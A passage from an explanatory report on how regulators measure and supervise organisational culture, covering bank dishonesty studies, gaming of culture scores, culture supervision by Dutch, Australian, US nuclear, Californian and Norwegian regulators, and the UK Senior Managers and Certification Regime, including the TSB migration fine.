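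Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*. According to the news site Inverse, they tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia, in total six times as many bankers as in the original. Some people cheated after the reminder, but not enough for the group's dishonesty to be statistically significant.

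At least three things could explain the difference. The original bank did trading and investment, while the later ones were commercial banks. The countries also differed, and Rahwan and Fasolo interpret the results as a sign that banking culture varies between institutions and jurisdictions. Finally, the banks in the later test had chosen to take part. According to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to let researchers in. Because all three factors changed at once, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

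That problem can affect any culture study that relies on volunteers, as the FSCB's survey did. A regulator with the legal power to require access would have an advantage over academics here. We can't learn much about banking culture in general from one bank in 2014 and two in 2019, but the studies do show that a result from one firm may not hold at another.

### What happens when the score starts to matter

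In most of these studies, respondents had little to gain from a particular answer. If a regulator tied bonuses, licences or fines to the score, managers would try to raise the score whether or not safety improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suss and colleagues warn that this could happen to their own indicators.

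Managers can raise scores without anyone lying. They can remind staff that everyone's bonus depends on the result, hold the survey just after a pay rise, or mention that low scores bring visits from head office. Suppose a score has a correlation of −0.39 with accidents, and coaching then inflates some firms' scores more than others', by amounts that vary as much as the true scores did. If the coaching is unrelated to how good a firm's culture is, the correlation shrinks to −0.39/√2, or about −0.28. But firms with bad cultures have more to hide, so they may coach harder. If the correlation between culture and coaching is −0.5, the score's correlation with accidents shrinks to about −0.20, and the score explains only a quarter as much of the variation in accidents as it did before coaching. Meanwhile the average score rises, so the industry appears to the regulator to be improving.

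This kind of pressure can strongly affect injury records. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a reward. Opinions about managers are much easier to adjust than injury reports, because an injury is a physical event with a victim and often a witness.

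Measures built from a regulator's own records have the same problem as surveys. A bank could raise its score on the Bank of England's measure by submitting its returns on time, which would do no harm, or by frightening potential whistleblowers, if fewer reports to the regulator count in its favour. Similarly, nuclear workers may take few concerns to their regulator because they trust their managers or because they are afraid of them.

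Regulators can make gaming harder by drawing on many sources. *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture* (Reader and Gillespie, 2023) discusses supplementing surveys with social media, company reports and data on executives. Regulators can also change the indicators from time to time, as Suss and colleagues suggest, but then they can no longer compare one year with another, as happened to the FSCB when it changed a single word.

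### Why catastrophes cannot validate a survey

None of these studies tests whether a culture score predicts a disaster, and a direct test is close to impossible. Suppose a nuclear plant with a good culture has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation, on average, and one with a poor culture has them twice as often. An industry of 63 plants, split evenly between the two kinds, would have about one accident a decade. If the first one happened at a plant with a poor score, that would prove little, because there would be a 50% chance of it even if the scores had no predictive value. To have a good chance of showing a statistically significant difference, researchers would need around 50 accidents, which means more than 500 years of records, and the plants, staff and questionnaires would all have changed long before then.

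Morrow and colleagues used unplanned shutdowns and human errors because these happen often enough to count. The method assumes that small failures and large ones have the same causes. That is reasonable for reactor shutdowns, which are responses to faults in the system that a serious accident would involve. The nuclear results suggest it is less reasonable for injuries. Some warning signs also depend on people reporting them, so a company with a good culture may record more near misses than a careless one.

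The small number of AI labs would also make a correlation harder to detect. With 63 plants, a correlation needs to reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance. With six labs, it would need to reach about 0.81, far above anything in the workplace or nuclear studies. Researchers could get a larger sample by comparing teams inside each lab, as the study of 113 bank units did. But the teams in one lab answer to the same executives, so this comparison could not detect a fault among those executives that affected all the teams equally.

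## What happened when regulators assessed culture themselves?

A regulator can go beyond staff surveys by examining a company's executives directly, investigating what went wrong after a scandal, or looking for patterns in the mistakes that staff make. Five regulators have tried some version of this. All had legal powers that the FSCB lacked, but they have been reluctant to use them against a bad culture in itself.

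| Regulator | What it examined | Who did the work | Power it used | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch central bank, from 2010 | How boards and teams make decisions | Supervisors, including psychologists | Private pressure on the firm | Hard for outsiders to tell |
| Australia's bank regulator, 2017–2022 | One bank's governance, accountability and culture | A panel of three | A$1 billion of extra required capital | The bank carried out an agreed plan |
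| US nuclear regulator, from 2006 | Patterns in inspection findings | Plant inspectors | Closer inspection | Two formal culture issues since 2015 |
| California, under a 2019 law | Safety culture at electric utilities | Assessors working for the state | A certificate that limits liability for wildfires | Utilities agree to act on the findings |
| Norway's oil regulator, from 2002 | How companies promote a sound culture | Its ordinary supervisors | None, by choice | Company programmes and new questions for executives |

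### Watching boards in the Netherlands

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010, after the financial crisis convinced it that checking figures was no longer enough. It wanted to reach "the people who pull the strings", as it explains in its book on the method, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. It hired organisational psychologists and change management specialists because the work needs different skills from ordinary bank supervision. Its teams interview directors and sit in on board meetings to see how the group reaches decisions, how members talk to each other and what they take for granted.

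According to VoxEU's *Supervising culture and behaviour*, the first 52 examinations covered 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices. *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a case study of the method by Britain's audit and corporate governance regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reports that boards often leaned towards "consensus and optimism". As a result, they missed important risks or discussed them too briefly, and members could come to feel that dissent was unwelcome. The council also noted that DNB spends less time on how culture develops lower down the organisation.

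*Moving from reflex to reflection*, DNB's round-up of its work at 19 banks, reports that a particular concern about behaviour or culture prompted most of the examinations. DNB studies groups, usually the executive or supervisory board, and does not judge individuals. It followed some banks for several years.

The findings on each firm are confidential, so nobody outside DNB can say how well this works. Even if DNB published them, comparing the assessed firms with others would be misleading, because DNB mostly picks firms it is already worried about. Those firms might do worse later because they started out worse, or improve because firms examined at their lowest point tend to recover anyway.

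DNB has kept the programme going for 16 years and still states on its web page *Behaviour and culture in the financial sector* that it can "press for adjustment" when it sees an unhealthy culture. But Steven Maijoor, its chair of supervision, is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part". In an interview for Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he said that supervisors ultimately care about behaviour, which governance affects, and that they shouldn't be too philosophical about it. Mirea Raaijmakers, a former senior supervisor at DNB, told Starling Insights that people need to "feel the pain" before they really change. She gave the example of Australia, which she said had taken up some of DNB's work after experiencing pain of its own.

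### A capital charge in Australia

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest. A series of incidents had damaged the bank's reputation, and APRA asked a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability (APRA, 2018).

The panel concluded that the bank's "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution". It found widespread complacency, unclear accountability, and a board and committees that did too little to challenge management. The bank also rewarded managers even when customers did badly, according to Banking Day's *APRA removes CBA capital impost*. The Mandarin's *Morrison*, a news report on the inquiry, lists among the faults a workplace so collegial that people criticised each other too little. A staff survey could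 easily miss that fault, since people who enjoy working together may give their employer high marks.

APRA raised Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion instead of fining it. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. International rules set the basic requirement at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so the add-on had the same effect as A$12.5 billion of extra risk-weighted assets. The bank's main capital ratio fell by 0.27 percentage points to 9.8%, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*. The bank still owned the money but could no longer use it to support new lending or pay it out to shareholders. If equity costs a bank 6 percentage points a year more than debt, the add-on cost about A$60 million a year, under 1% of the bank's earnings. The public criticism and the conditions for removing the add-on probably mattered more.

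As part of those conditions, Commonwealth Bank (2018) signed an undertaking to agree a remedial plan with APRA within 60 days. The plan had to give each action a deadline and a responsible executive, and an independent reviewer approved by APRA would report on progress every three months. APRA (2020) halved the charge after seeing progress, and APRA (2022) removed the rest, more than four years after imposing it.

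This is the clearest example of a regulator finding fault with a culture and getting a company to respond. It is harder to say how much the culture changed, because the reviewer was checking whether the bank had completed its plan. A bank can make visible changes, such as clarifying responsibilities and revising bonuses, while its people remain as reluctant to criticise each other as before. APRA's charge was also not the only pressure on the bank. During those years, Australia was holding a public inquiry into misconduct across its financial industry and introducing a personal accountability law for bank executives.

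APRA then looked for similar problems at other firms before they caused a scandal. It required the firms to assess themselves. GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* contrasts this light-touch method with DNB's visits. From 2021 APRA also surveyed employees about risk culture, starting with a pilot at general insurers, and showed firms how they compared with their peers. Unlike the FSCB, APRA had the power to act on the results. That power makes the survey more useful to a supervisor, but it also gives managers a stronger reason to coach staff on their answers.

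### Reading culture from inspections in the United States

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide how to respond to both the damage and the plant's culture. Its staff proposed either regulating safety culture or routinely inspecting it, but the commissioners rejected both options in 2004. According to the NRC's *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023), the commissioners also told staff to rely on what inspectors observed and not to survey plant workers. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out an expectation that everyone the agency regulates, including suppliers of safety equipment, will maintain a positive safety culture. The agency still lists the statement among its policies but cannot penalise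 a company for failing to meet it.

Inspectors instead infer culture from ordinary mistakes. If an inspector finds that technicians skipped a step while servicing a pump, the inspector rates how much the mistake matters for safety and then chooses the category that best explains it. Until 2026 there were 23 categories, of which 14 concerned human performance, 6 concerned finding and fixing problems, and 3 concerned whether staff felt free to raise concerns. Six findings in the same category within 12 months made a "theme". If the theme lasted for three assessment periods in a row, the NRC could declare a "cross-cutting issue", its formal warning that many mistakes had a common cause.

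The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) counts only two cross-cutting issues since 2015, when the agency raised the threshold for a theme from four findings to six. At the old threshold there would have been 89 themes, half of which lasted for a single assessment period. NRC staff took this as a sign that plants correct themselves without the agency stepping in. Some inspectors concluded instead that the thresholds were too high for the programme to do anything. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

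The indicator has some predictive value. The NRC reports that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of its best-performing group within a year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event, one that could have led to reactor damage if more had gone wrong. The first result is partly circular, because inspection findings largely determine whether a plant leaves the top group, and a plant with many findings is more likely to have six of the same kind. The second is more convincing because it concerns events at the plant. Neither result shows that the categories inspectors picked had any predictive value beyond a simple count of findings.

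The NRC sorts plants into columns by performance and assesses culture directly only at plants in the column for repeated serious failings. Its inspectors use observation, interviews and focus groups. The review team judged these assessments highly effective at finding what had caused a plant's decline, but the agency was less successful at getting plants to act before they declined. The team proposed several remedies, including a culture assessment at every plant every two or three years, which it estimated would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. The office that runs the programme chose less resource-intensive ones. According to the NRC's *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* (2023), these were better training, a broader procedure for following up concerns, and a prompt for managers to raise culture with plants during regular reviews.

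Since then the agency has been simplifying the programme. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. Some commenters from industry and elsewhere wanted it to drop the culture categories, since plants already monitor their own culture. NRC staff recommended keeping them, partly because nothing else in the oversight process tracked safety culture. But they proposed cutting the 23 categories to the three broad areas, saying that inspectors and plants were wasting time arguing over which category fitted a mistake with several causes. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved the change and asked staff to reconsider the thresholds too.

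The same decision had a less obvious effect on oversight of culture. The NRC rates findings by colour, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red. Before 2015, two white findings in one area of performance could move a plant to the column where inspectors independently considered whether culture had contributed. From 2015 it took three, and the 2023 review found no sign that anyone had thought about how this would affect oversight of culture. Now no number of white findings is enough, though inspectors can still ask for a separate culture inspection.

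The wider programme is shrinking as well. In February 2026 staff proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38% (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026), and in March the NRC (2026) adopted a leaner oversight process. Fewer inspections will probably produce fewer findings, and so less evidence about safety culture.

### Certificates in California

California offers electric utilities a large financial benefit for cooperating with safety culture assessments. In summer 2019, after wildfire liabilities had pushed Pacific Gas and Electric into bankruptcy that January, the state passed Assembly Bill 1054, which called for yearly assessments. The assessors have used workforce surveys, managers' own assessments and interviews. A utility must meet several conditions to get a safety certificate, and it can meet one of them by agreeing to act on the findings of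 its latest assessment. If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, the state presumes that the company acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt, and it limits how much the company must pay back to a state wildfire fund.

Since the certificate depends on agreeing to the findings and not on a high score, a utility has less reason to coach its staff. The drawback is that a utility with a poor culture can hold one too, because the certificate is not a judgement that the culture is good. The state certified Southern California Edison in December 2024, a month before the Eaton fire started in a canyon crossed by the company's transmission lines, though one fire cannot show whether the assessments work.

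### Norway's duty to have a sound culture

Norway went further than any other country in 2002, when its offshore regulations began requiring companies to encourage a "sound health, safety and environment culture". The regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority and now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, let each company decide what that meant.

The regulator wanted oil companies to think about how decisions at every level affect safety, but many bought surveys and programmes from consultants that were aimed at individual workers. One official recalled T-shirts that read "I am responsible for safety here". The regulator removed the word "everyone" from the rule's original wording about taking responsibility, to discourage companies from focusing on individuals. *Regulating the Intangible*, by Antonsen and colleagues, reports this from interviews with eight people at the regulator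 and 13 at oil companies.

Officials said that the regulator had a policy of never using the culture duty as the legal basis for an order. One investigation team considered doing so and decided against it. An official who had come to support the duty still hoped that nobody would ever base a decision on it. The regulator introduced the duty as a deliberate strategy, but Kringen, whose doctoral thesis followed the duty's early years, thought that the strategy eventually faded. The regulator also surveys petroleum workers about safety conditions every two years, according to Navingo Career's *Safety Culture Discussion on International Regulators' Forum*. The survey does not depend on the duty.

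The duty did give officials a reason to question senior managers, and they began asking what information the managers had that showed how safe the company really was. According to one official, the managers couldn't answer and cited monthly accident statistics instead. This was useful to learn, because at American nuclear plants injury rates had little to do with how well the staff ran the reactor.

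### Should regulators leave culture alone?

In a 2013 book chapter, Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt argued that regulators should not prescribe or enforce norms and assumptions, which are hard to see and harder to change. They wanted regulators to focus on safety management systems, meaning the procedures, training and reporting that a company can alter and an inspector can check. They also warned that regulating culture could make companies less safe by diverting effort from "more manifest safety issues" to understanding the concept (quoted in Bye et al., 2015, *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*). Other critics accused Norway of "window dressing".

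Antonsen and colleagues reply that vagueness is not unusual in safety law. Norway already required offshore work to be "prudent", and maritime rules require "good seamanship", but nobody has defined either term exactly. They also argue that, besides inspecting and punishing, a regulator can publish guidance, hold seminars and put a subject on an industry's agenda, and that confusion may even help by making companies look for risks in places they would normally ignore. In their view, nobody needs to audit whether a company has a sound culture.

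However, they accept that the confusion may have drawn attention away from design and technical safety, which is Grote and Weichbrodt's main complaint. Some company managers said they would have run their culture programmes anyway. None of the 21 people interviewed worked on the front line, and the study did not measure whether accidents became rarer. The officials who praised the duty were also defending their own agency's work. The duty seems to have started conversations, some of them valuable, but there is little evidence that it made oil platforms safer.

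Norway's experience therefore mostly supports Grote and Weichbrodt on whether to write a good culture into law. A legal duty that the regulator has decided never to enforce is closer to a policy statement, and the NRC got the same result in 2011 without a regulation. California's experience also supports them to some extent, since its certificate depends on a promise to carry out recommendations, which is much easier to check than a culture.

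The Australian case is harder for Grote and Weichbrodt to explain. An inspector could have confirmed that Commonwealth Bank had risk controls, committees and a board. An inquiry limited to such systems might have missed the complacency and excessive politeness that kept them from working. But APRA mostly enforced remedies that Grote and Weichbrodt would accept, such as a timetable and a named executive for each action. APRA used culture to work out what had gone wrong and then ordered changes it could check. Maijoor's preference for governance is consistent with this approach.

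The dispute also wrongly presents rules and culture as alternatives, since the American method depends on both. An NRC inspector can see a pattern in a plant's mistakes only because detailed rules define what counts as a mistake and inspectors are there to find them. An AI regulator that copied this method without such rules would have very few findings to sort. The Dutch method doesn't need detailed rules, since a psychologist can observe a board meeting even if nobody has broken one, but the regulator must have the power to attend without the board's consent.

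## How does the UK make senior bankers personally answerable?

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which began in March 2016, British banks must tell their regulators in advance which senior person answers for which part of the business, so the regulators know whom to question when something goes wrong. APRA also made Commonwealth Bank name an executive for each action in its remedial plan, but only after a series of scandals.

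The idea came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which Parliament set up in 2012 in response to the financial crisis and the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In its 2013 report, the commission concluded that top bankers had "dodged accountability for failings on their watch" by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Both excuses could be true. The chief executive of a huge bank may not know what one trading desk is doing, and each member of a committee that approves a bad product may have relied on the others. The commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", so specific people had to be responsible.

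Regulators vetted bankers under an older system, the Approved Persons Regime, but critics complained that the number of approvals it required distracted regulators from the people who made the important decisions.

### Naming people in advance

A senior manager needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or both before starting the job. The designated roles include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and some non-executives, such as the chairs of the board and its risk and audit committees. A catch-all role covers the most senior person in charge of any other area, so a bank can't leave a department without a senior manager.

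A bank must satisfy itself that a candidate is fit and proper before it applies for approval. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and interviewed around 5% of candidates. It had never formally rejected anyone. However, firms can withdraw an application before the decision, and they withdrew 98 that year, some of which were probably refusals in effect.

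Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The bank must also produce a responsibilities map, which describes its overall management and governance. Reading the statements alongside the map exposes gaps. For example, if the head of operations and the head of technology each think the other supervises an important supplier, neither statement will mention it.

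The regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, and a bank has to give each one to a senior manager. The list includes the bank's approach to outsourcing, the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements and the adoption of its culture.

Every large British bank has a named person responsible for its culture, though it is less clear what that person could be punished for. A regulator can fine a senior manager for failing to take reasonable steps, but a poor culture does not in itself break a rule. The responsibility probably matters most in supervision, because the regulator knows who should explain bad survey results.

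### The staff below them

The next tier consists of people who could do significant harm to the bank or its customers, such as traders and mortgage advisers. Their employer, rather than the regulators, has to certify that they are fit and proper when they start and every year after that. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) puts the number of certified people at about 139,000 across the financial industry. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending this duty, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), but it still applies.

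Conduct rules cover almost everyone who works in a bank. Staff must act with integrity, work with due skill, care and diligence, and be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, make sure it follows the regulators' rules, and delegate sensibly. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* recommends, for instance, that a departing manager write handover notes on every continuing matter the successor would expect to know about. This makes it harder for a new manager to blame a problem on a predecessor.

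A bank must notify the regulators if it gives someone a formal written warning, suspends them, dismisses them or cuts their pay for breaking these rules. It must also tell the person's next employer what it knows. Before hiring a senior manager or a certified employee, a bank must get a reference covering the candidate's conduct from each relevant employer of the past six years. These regulatory references exist because people with poor records used to move quietly from one firm to another.

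The rules on pay are older than the SMCR and support it. A bank must hold back part of a senior banker's bonus for a set period and pay much of it in shares or similar instruments. Suppose a bank awards an executive £500,000, pays £200,000 at once and spreads the rest over several years. If a serious failure in the executive's area comes to light in the second year, the bank can cancel the unpaid part (malus) and, if necessary, reclaim what it has already paid (clawback). The commission wanted stronger rules. It proposed deferring bonuses for up to ten years, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers, and letting regulators cancel all of a senior banker's outstanding deferred pay if the bank needed a taxpayer bailout.

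### The duty of responsibility

The regulators can fine senior managers who break the conduct rules. They can also use the duty of responsibility, which Parliament wrote into the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2017), a senior manager is guilty of misconduct if

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement,
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred, and
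3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

This duty deals with both of the excuses the commission objected to. A manager who didn't know about a breach is still liable if a competent person in the same job would have found out, and a manager who was one vote among twelve is liable if the breach was in their area. But if the executive in charge took sensible precautions and the bank broke a rule anyway, the executive is not liable.

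The commission also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, and Parliament agreed. Under the 2013 law, a senior manager was guilty unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Lawyers who advise banks were alarmed. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued that the existing system had worked reasonably well for over ten years, which was hard to believe a year after the LIBOR scandal. It had a better objection to the reversal, which it said smacked of "changing the rules to win the game". If a regulator can't satisfy a court that someone broke the rules, it argued, it is unfair to punish that person for failing to prove that they didn't.

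The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that executives know far more than regulators do about what they did and why. Suppose a bank mis-sells a product, and years later nobody can find any record of whether the executive in charge questioned the sales figures. The regulator would normally lose that case, but with the burden reversed the executive would lose it. A reversal therefore rewards executives who keep good records, but it may also encourage them to spend their time creating a paper trail.

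Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof in May 2016, two months after the SMCR began. The new law, in *Part 2 Financial services*, deleted the clause that made managers prove their innocence and added the lack of reasonable steps to the definition of the misconduct. The regulator now has to prove all three parts of the test.

Neither the law nor the regulators define "reasonable steps" exactly. When the FCA consulted on how to enforce the new duty, it proposed a non-exhaustive list of considerations. The old regime had also required senior people to take reasonable steps to make sure that their business followed the rules. In a 2012 case, a tribunal said that what this meant depended on all the circumstances, and it cleared John Pottage, a UBS executive whom the regulator had wanted to fine £100,000. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that the duty itself had arguably not changed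 much. The documents probably matter more, because under the old system a regulator might have to spend months establishing who had been in charge of what, whereas the statement of responsibilities is now on file before the investigation begins.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The commission also wanted to jail senior bankers for reckless misconduct, and Parliament created a criminal offence in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager commits it by making or agreeing to a decision about how the bank does business, or by failing to try to stop one, while aware that it could cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must also fall far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position, and the decision must cause the bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

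CMS Law-Now objected to criminalising individuals when boards make the key decisions together. The offence addresses this by covering managers who only agreed to the decision. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager knew of the danger, and that this particular decision, among everything else going wrong at the time, caused the bank to fail.

There is no public record of a prosecution for the offence. It does not apply to decisions made before March 2016, so it does not cover the people who led banks into the 2008 crisis, and few British banks have failed since 2016. The best-known exception is the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which the Bank of England sold to HSBC in March 2023 after a run on its American parent. The lack of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence of whether the offence deters anyone.

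### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The failed computer migration at TSB in 2018 shows how the parts work together. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it onto a version of Sabadell's system. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, to build and run the new platform. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had come from Sabadell, where he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

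According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explaining his fine, Abarca held the catch-all senior manager role from the day the SMCR began. His statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. Under TSB's responsibilities map, he was accountable for building the programme and carrying it out effectively, and executives stayed accountable for their parts of the migration even when they delegated the work. TSB had split the prescribed responsibility for outsourcing between two senior managers, and Abarca's share included the relationship with SABIS.

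This mattered because several groups shared the work of the migration. The board oversaw it, an executive committee ran it, Abarca chaired another committee that managed delivery, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. That would have made it easy for executives to avoid blame under the old system, but here only one executive answered for whether SABIS was ready.

TSB had warnings before the migration. In 2017 it moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each of them. That October the chief risk officer reported to the board that TSB still could not understand the risks in the service SABIS would provide. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important services, and TSB had no contracts with them. Abarca was instrumental in TSB's decision to postpone the migration from November 2017, but the new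 plan quickly fell behind as well.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. It added that three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were prepared. SABIS had asked them only the day before, and most of the assurances came with caveats about unfinished work. A week later TSB gave Lloyds notice, ending its option to stay on a copy of the old system.

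On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for the board. One paragraph covered SABIS, which had confirmed that it "will have performed" its obligations by the time of the move. Abarca wrote that he was satisfied TSB could rely on this. When the board discussed the migration the next day, its papers included a 972-page memorandum but not the letter from SABIS.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking properly, and all 550 branches had failures. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

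The PRA fined Abarca under a conduct rule for senior managers, the one about taking reasonable steps to make sure that the business complies, and not under the duty of responsibility. Its findings match the duty's three parts anyway:

- **A breach by the firm.** In December 2022 the PRA had fined TSB £18.9 million for failing to manage its outsourcing to SABIS with due skill, care and diligence.
- **In the manager's area.** TSB's own documents gave Abarca the SABIS relationship.
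- **Without reasonable steps.** Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the problems of 2017. He did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances, or ask for an updated letter before he signed.

None of the missing steps was difficult. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, the day Abarca signed, so a further letter could have reported results instead of expectations. The PRA had also warned the industry in its guidance on the SMCR, which gave failing to monitor an outsourced service as an example of how an executive might become accountable.

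The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not explain how a better letter would have exposed the faults in configuration, capacity and coding that directly caused it. It didn't need to, because the rule TSB broke was about supervising its supplier, and Abarca's omissions were a large part of that poor supervision whether or not they caused the outage. The PRA judged that his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness, and it accepted that he had always believed TSB would not migrate until it was ready. A well-meaning executive can therefore be in breach by trusting a supplier too easily. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

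The PRA based the fine on his income from TSB in the tax year before the migration, £777,356.86. It chose a rate of 15% for seriousness and took off 30% because he settled early:

£777,356.86 × 0.15 ≈ £116,600

£116,600 × 0.70 = £81,620

The fine was about five and a half weeks of his gross pay. The PRA imposed it in April 2023, almost five years after the migration, and considered increasing it to deter others but decided this was unnecessary.

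## Did the UK regime change how banks behave?

The SMCR has probably made British banks clearer about who decides what, and it has given supervisors a specific person to contact when something worries them. It is much harder to say whether it has reduced misconduct. Most of the evidence is opinion, much of it from people who run the regime inside banks or need the regulators' approval to keep their jobs.

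### The regulator's evaluation

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, more than four years after it took effect for banks. It surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers and asked whether the SMCR had meaningfully changed behaviour at financial institutions. Of the 117 senior managers who answered, 94% said it had changed behaviour for the better, as did 96% of the 119 firms that replied.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a regulator was asking firms it supervises whether its own policy had worked. The PRA acknowledged this and advised some caution. The 96% also largely reflects the views of staff whose job was to make the SMCR work, because they answered on behalf of their firms. The only possible answers were better, worse or no change, so a manager who had seen slightly tidier handover notes would have given the same answer as one who had seen a bank transformed.

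Firms mostly described improvements to their procedures, such as better handovers between senior staff, clearer board responsibilities, and better training in compliance and ethics. These changes are useful, and an inspector can check them. But TSB had clear responsibilities too. They helped the PRA work out whom to fine but did not stop the bank from migrating before its supplier was ready.

The PRA's supervisors were less enthusiastic than the firms. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% said that the SMCR had helped them hold individuals to account; the rest did not, even though they had some reason to be loyal to the policy. Supervisors now often write to a bank after an important meeting and ask it to name the senior manager who will deal with each main risk. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, told bankers in 2018 to expect to be asked which senior manager was "on the hook" for each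 of the PRA's priorities.

The most plausible way for the regime to change behaviour day to day is through the questions executives expect from supervisors. An executive who expects a supervisor to ask about a weak computer system next quarter has a reason to fix it first. The PRA could test this by using its correspondence with banks to compare how long they took to fix such problems before and after 2016.

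### Notifications and pay

In about four and a half years to October 2020, firms notified the PRA only 16 times that they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. Senior managers held some 7,850 roles between them, so that is one notification for every 2,200 roles per year:

7,850 roles × 4.5 years ÷ 16 notifications ≈ 2,200

A bank with 50 senior manager roles would send one notification roughly every 44 years. The true rate per person is a little higher because some people hold more than one role. Firms also sent 104 notifications about the much larger group of certified staff. The PRA said it was hard to know what number would be appropriate, but this number seemed modest.

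Senior bankers may have behaved well, but a bank that wants to avoid trouble can also let someone resign quietly before any disciplinary process starts. The PRA reminded firms that their duty to notify applies regardless of any private arrangement with an employee, which suggests that it had such resignations in mind.

Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut the variable pay of someone responsible. If these were spread evenly, about 220 came after the SMCR began, almost twice the number of conduct rule notifications the PRA received over a longer period. The figures can differ because a bank can reduce a bonus for weak risk management without finding that the person broke a conduct rule. Banks seem more willing to cut a colleague's pay than to record a finding of misconduct against them.

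The Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts. The rules on bonuses predated the SMCR, and most banks treated a manager's regulatory responsibilities as one item among many in a yearly appraisal.

A finding of misconduct is serious for the employee partly because it follows them to their next job. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said the references they received were always or mostly good enough to judge whether a candidate was suitable. But firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment, and the PRA worried that references might be unnecessarily punitive. A system meant to stop bad bankers from moving between firms may therefore discourage banks from recording small failings honestly.

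### Did bank staff notice a difference?

The PRA also cited the Banking Standards Board's staff survey. The share of staff who agreed that senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence than the PRA's own survey, because tens of thousands of ordinary employees answered it and had no particular reason to please the PRA. With samples this large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the eight-point rise.

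This evidence doesn't show that the SMCR caused the rise. The first survey took place after the regime began, so nobody knows what the same staff would have said in 2015. The mix of participating firms also changed, though this hardly affected the early results. There was no control group of similar firms outside the regime.

Seven of the eight points of the rise came between 2016 and 2017, which fits the idea that the new regime initially frightened executives into better habits. But investment banking hardly shared in that year's gains across the survey, although the SMCR covered it too. If personal accountability was the main cause, it is odd that it had so little effect on the part of the industry that produced the LIBOR scandal.

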